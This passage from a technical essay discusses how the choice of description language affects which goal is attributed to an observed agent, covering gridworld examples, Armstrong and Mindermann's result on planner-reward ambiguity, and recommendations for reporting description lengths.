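An unreliable agent provides evidence about its goal more slowly. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it always goes towards the cheese, each choice gives one bit of evidence. If it does so 80% of the time, each choice gives 0.28 bits on average (0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses). It would then take about 43 choices, instead of 12, for the evidence to match the length of a 12-bit goal description. Differences between languages therefore last longer for agents that make many mistakes, as people do.

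MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not penalize a utility function for having a long description. When the utility function is unknown, they look for the best predictor within a chosen class of functions, so adding functions to the class can never lower the score. The choice of class takes the place of a description-length penalty, and it is just as much a choice of language.

### Rewards that predict the same actions

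If two rewards predict the observed actions equally well, the evidence gap between them is zero and stays zero however many restarts the observer sees. The attributed goal then depends only on the choice of language.

The choice of language often changes the attributed goal. For the agent next to (5,2), a 0/1 reward function predicts every action if and only if it is 1 at (5,2) and 0 at the 12 other cells within two steps. The remaining 51 cells can take either value, so $2^{51}$ reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly. They all have the same description length in the one-bit table. The sparse list ranks A first because A is the only one that rewards a single cell, (5,2). In the grammar, "row = 1 + col + col" is three bits shorter than A, so its prior odds against A are 8 to 1, and further restarts from the same four cells will not change those odds.

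Restarting the agent elsewhere will distinguish between the candidate goals. Suppose it starts at (0,7), walks down to row 5, turns left and stops at (5,2). An agent pursuing B would have stayed at (0,7), since that is an odd cell. One that wanted odd rows would have stopped after a single step, and one that pursued "row = 1 + col + col" would have gone to (1,0), which is two steps nearer than (5,2). This single walk therefore rules out all three goals. An observer who can choose the experiment can look for starting cells where the leading candidates predict different actions, which is usually much more efficient than accumulating repeated observations.

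Some rewards, such as A and "twice A", lead to the same predictions wherever the agent starts. A language can still assign them different description lengths, but the observer can learn nothing about the agent from that difference.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure removes this ambiguity by giving a utility function the same score after any rescaling, including multiplication by a negative number. A mouse that always runs from the cheese is therefore scored as equally goal-directed towards cheese as one that always runs to it. They note that the score could be made negative for a system that does worse than chance. But a mouse that runs from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and be consistently wrong about where to find it. An observer can tell these apart by assuming that the mouse is competent, but not if its competence also has to be inferred.

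### When the observer must also infer the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann find that a length penalty fails to exclude copying and reversed rewards when the observer must also infer the planner. They assume the observer has the best possible evidence, knowing the environment and the agent's whole policy $\pi$, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

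Compatibility alone excludes no reward, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns $\pi$. This is a severe problem for an assistant that tries to serve the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

They then add a preference for short descriptions and ask whether it helps. Three pairs are compatible with every policy and obviously uninformative:

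- the *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$, which returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, with the reward that is 0 everywhere;
- the *greedy* planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the copying reward $R_\pi$;
- the *anti-greedy* planner $-p_g$, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with $-R_\pi$.

A minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner reverses the reward before planning, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The argument builds these planner-reward pairs from six basic operations.

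| Operation | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | a planner $p$ | the pair $(p, 0)$ |
| $f_2$ | a reward $R$ | the pair $(p_g, R)$ |
| $f_3$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the pair $(-p, -R)$ |
| $f_5$ | a policy $\pi$ | the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ |
| $f_6$ | a policy $\pi$ | the copying reward $R_\pi$ |

Applying $f_3$ to any compatible pair recovers the policy. Applying $f_5$ and then $f_1$ to the policy gives the indifferent pair, while applying $f_6$ and then $f_2$ gives the greedy pair. Applying $f_4$ to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these three sequences, each starting from the original pair, nor $f_4$ by itself, adds more than $c$ bits to the length of the shortest program for a pair. They argue that $c$ should be small in any sensible programming language,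 where, for example, the greedy planner is little more than a loop that keeps the best action found so far.

Let $(p, R)$ be the compatible pair with the shortest program. Each route turns it into a degenerate pair and adds at most $c$ bits, so all three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ bits of the minimum. For reversed goals, $f_4$ adds at most $c$ bits and is its own inverse, so the lengths of $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ differ by at most $c$.

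How damaging this is depends on $c$. If $c$ is 20 bits, the theorem still allows the simplest pair to have prior odds of about a million to one over each degenerate pair, and no observation can reduce those odds, because all these pairs yield the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a gap of $c$ bits as no real difference in complexity. An observer who takes $2^{-L}$ literally as a prior can disagree, but then relies on a margin of a few bits in one particular language, which an equally reasonable language could remove. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem is false in a language that encodes the true pair as the string "0" and makes every other pair extremely long.

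The theorem does not apply to most small reward languages because they cannot express the operations it relies on. A list of cells, for example, cannot express $f_3$, but it cannot describe an agent's biases either. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) uses a prior over utility functions to penalise those "specifically suited to be fulfilled by the structure in question". A length penalty can do this as long as the observer holds the planner fixed and the language is too limited to compute the policy.

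Counting computing time does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding either the running time or its logarithm to the program's length. The indifferent pair is not penalised, because it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower if it has to compute the policy once for each possible action. On the grid that is five times, which would add 2.3 bits under the logarithmic rule. But if the planner can read the reward's source code, it can detect a copying reward and run the policy inside it just once.

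They also reject limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could still meet that requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

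### Is the true pair longer?

The theorem shows that the degenerate planner-reward pairs have short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal arguments, that these descriptions are shorter than that of the pair a thoughtful person would accept as the true one.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a realistic pair of planner and reward function has to specify how irrational a person is in every situation. For example, showing people the last digits of their social security number changes what they will pay for goods, and a complete account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so picking one account requires information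 that the policy does not contain. People have long tried to find a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

One objection is that these arguments compare the wrong lengths. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the true pair may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The theorem does not exclude this possibility. If it holds, the shortest program for the policy contains the true planner and the true reward, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, are slightly longer than the true pair.

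The same argument seems to undermine physics too. One could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, or with no law and a starting state that lists every event. Both explanations are about as short as the best one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws of nature.

Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the two cases differ. Physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy, and they could do so with unlimited data. Splitting a known policy into a goal and a planner is a further step that no data can settle. Defenders can also point out that the true pair lets one calculate both the policy and how far each action falls short of the ideal, which is a complicated function of the state. For the degenerate pairs that function is trivial. So the true pair must take longer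 to describe than the policy unless there is a short way to compute the shortfalls from the policy, and nobody has found one. Critics can reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, because a short way does exist if the shortest program for the policy already contains the true pair.

The disagreement comes down to one term in an equation. Any compatible pair determines the policy through $f_3$, so up to a constant

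$$K(p, R) = K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of bits needed to pick out the pair for someone who already has that program. It is near zero for the degenerate pairs. If it is large for the true pair, as the conjecture has it, the razor selects a degenerate pair. If it is small, the true pair and the degenerate ones have the same length up to a constant, and their order depends on the constant, which is the part that changes with the language. The razor can give a robust answer in this dispute only if it is a bad one. Even an observer who is lucky with the constant has to separate the true pair from its reversed twin, which is never more than $c$ bits away.

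In the grid example, the total length may reveal little about the goal. Suppose an agent heads for (5,2) but takes a wrong turn in five cells. Listing those cells and the action taken in each requires 38.9 bits. The observer can include this list in the planner, which makes the five turns mistakes, or use the whole policy to define a copying reward, which makes them part of what the agent wants. Both descriptions contain the same 38.9 bits, and the rest of their lengths differ only by the bits needed to encode a few operations.

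Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as roughly rational that can't be derived from behaviour. They suggest that people already share many of these, since people often agree about what others want. They also consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards are better than his, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. These two rewards are exact opposites, but her decision procedure can show which one she has. She wants the money if the procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and she wants to flatter Bob if it uses his manner and calls when she is likely to lose. The observer must know what the variables in the procedure stand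 for, which is harder to establish for a brain than for a short program with descriptive variable names.

### Comparisons in the literature

No published study seems to have scored the same reward functions in several languages and reported how the attributed goal changes, but related work covers parts of this comparison. Abel and Ho list eleven kinds of goal language, from ordinary rewards to temporal logic and reward programs. They compare what each can express and which algorithms it supports, but not how long goals are in each. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) defines three prior distributions over one family of temporal logic formulas, which amount to three codes for the same expressions. It evaluates the inferred formulas by their similarity to the true ones, which reached 90%, rather than by their length in bits. Xu and Rivera's measure compares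 two ways of sampling policies but doesn't fix which two, so the same policy can have several scores. Other researchers have compared languages for concepts and for bit strings, but not for rewards.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes work that translates several popular formal languages into reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. With such a translator, a researcher could compare languages by measuring the description length of each goal in a set, both in its original language and as an automaton, and checking whether the same demonstrations lead to the same attributed goal. Goals that depend on history would be particularly useful to test, since the four rewards on the grid do not depend on it.

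Work on a related problem suggests that the choice of language would matter most for agents of limited ability. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) had to choose a reference machine to weight the environments of an intelligence test. It observes that extremely powerful agents would score well on any machine, given some practice, but that the choice is important for more limited agents. For instance, a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists.

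### What to report

A description length in bits is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies the language in enough detail for someone else to recompute the length. For a grammar, that means stating the productions and their probabilities, and for a prequential code, it means stating the architecture, the training procedure and the order of the data. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set a good example by including the representation class and the prior over tasks in their formal problem statement.

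The report should also give the precision of the numbers. On the grid, A beats a plain list of actions after 14 restarts with a one-bit table, and after 111 with 8 bits per cell. If there is a feature menu or a library, readers need to know what it contains, whether the total includes its length, and whether anyone adjusted it after seeing the demonstrations. If part of a score is missing, stating this is enough. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022), which learns reusable skills from demonstrations, writes the description length as the length of a message plus the length of the model. It explains that it minimises only the message length, and that the complexity of a neural network is difficult to measure.

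Search effort matters because most lengths are upper limits. A researcher can state which expressions the search covered, how long it ran, and whether it proved any of the lengths minimal. The search should cover rival goals as well as shorter expressions of the favoured goal, because "mod2 row" and "row = 1 + col + col" changed the result on the grid without making A or B any longer.

A report can also give the attribution in several languages, with the margin in each. For the agent next to (5,2) after six restarts, the report might look like this. The candidates are A to D and a plain list of the actions, except in the row for the wider search.

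| Language | Best explanation | Total bits | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-feature menu, own length left out | A | 6.2 | B, 18.2 |
| Sparse list | A | 12.0 | plain list, 27.9 |
| Eight-symbol grammar | B | 24 | A, 27 |
| Eight-symbol grammar, wider search by hand | odd rows | 23.3 | B and "row = 1 + col + col", 24 |
| One-bit table | no goal | 27.9 | A, 64 |

Attributions with small margins are fragile. B's 3-bit lead disappears after two more restarts, and the odd rows' 0.7-bit lead disappears after one. More of the same evidence would not overturn A's 15.9-bit lead with the sparse list, but a reader who prefers the grammar has no reason to accept that attribution.
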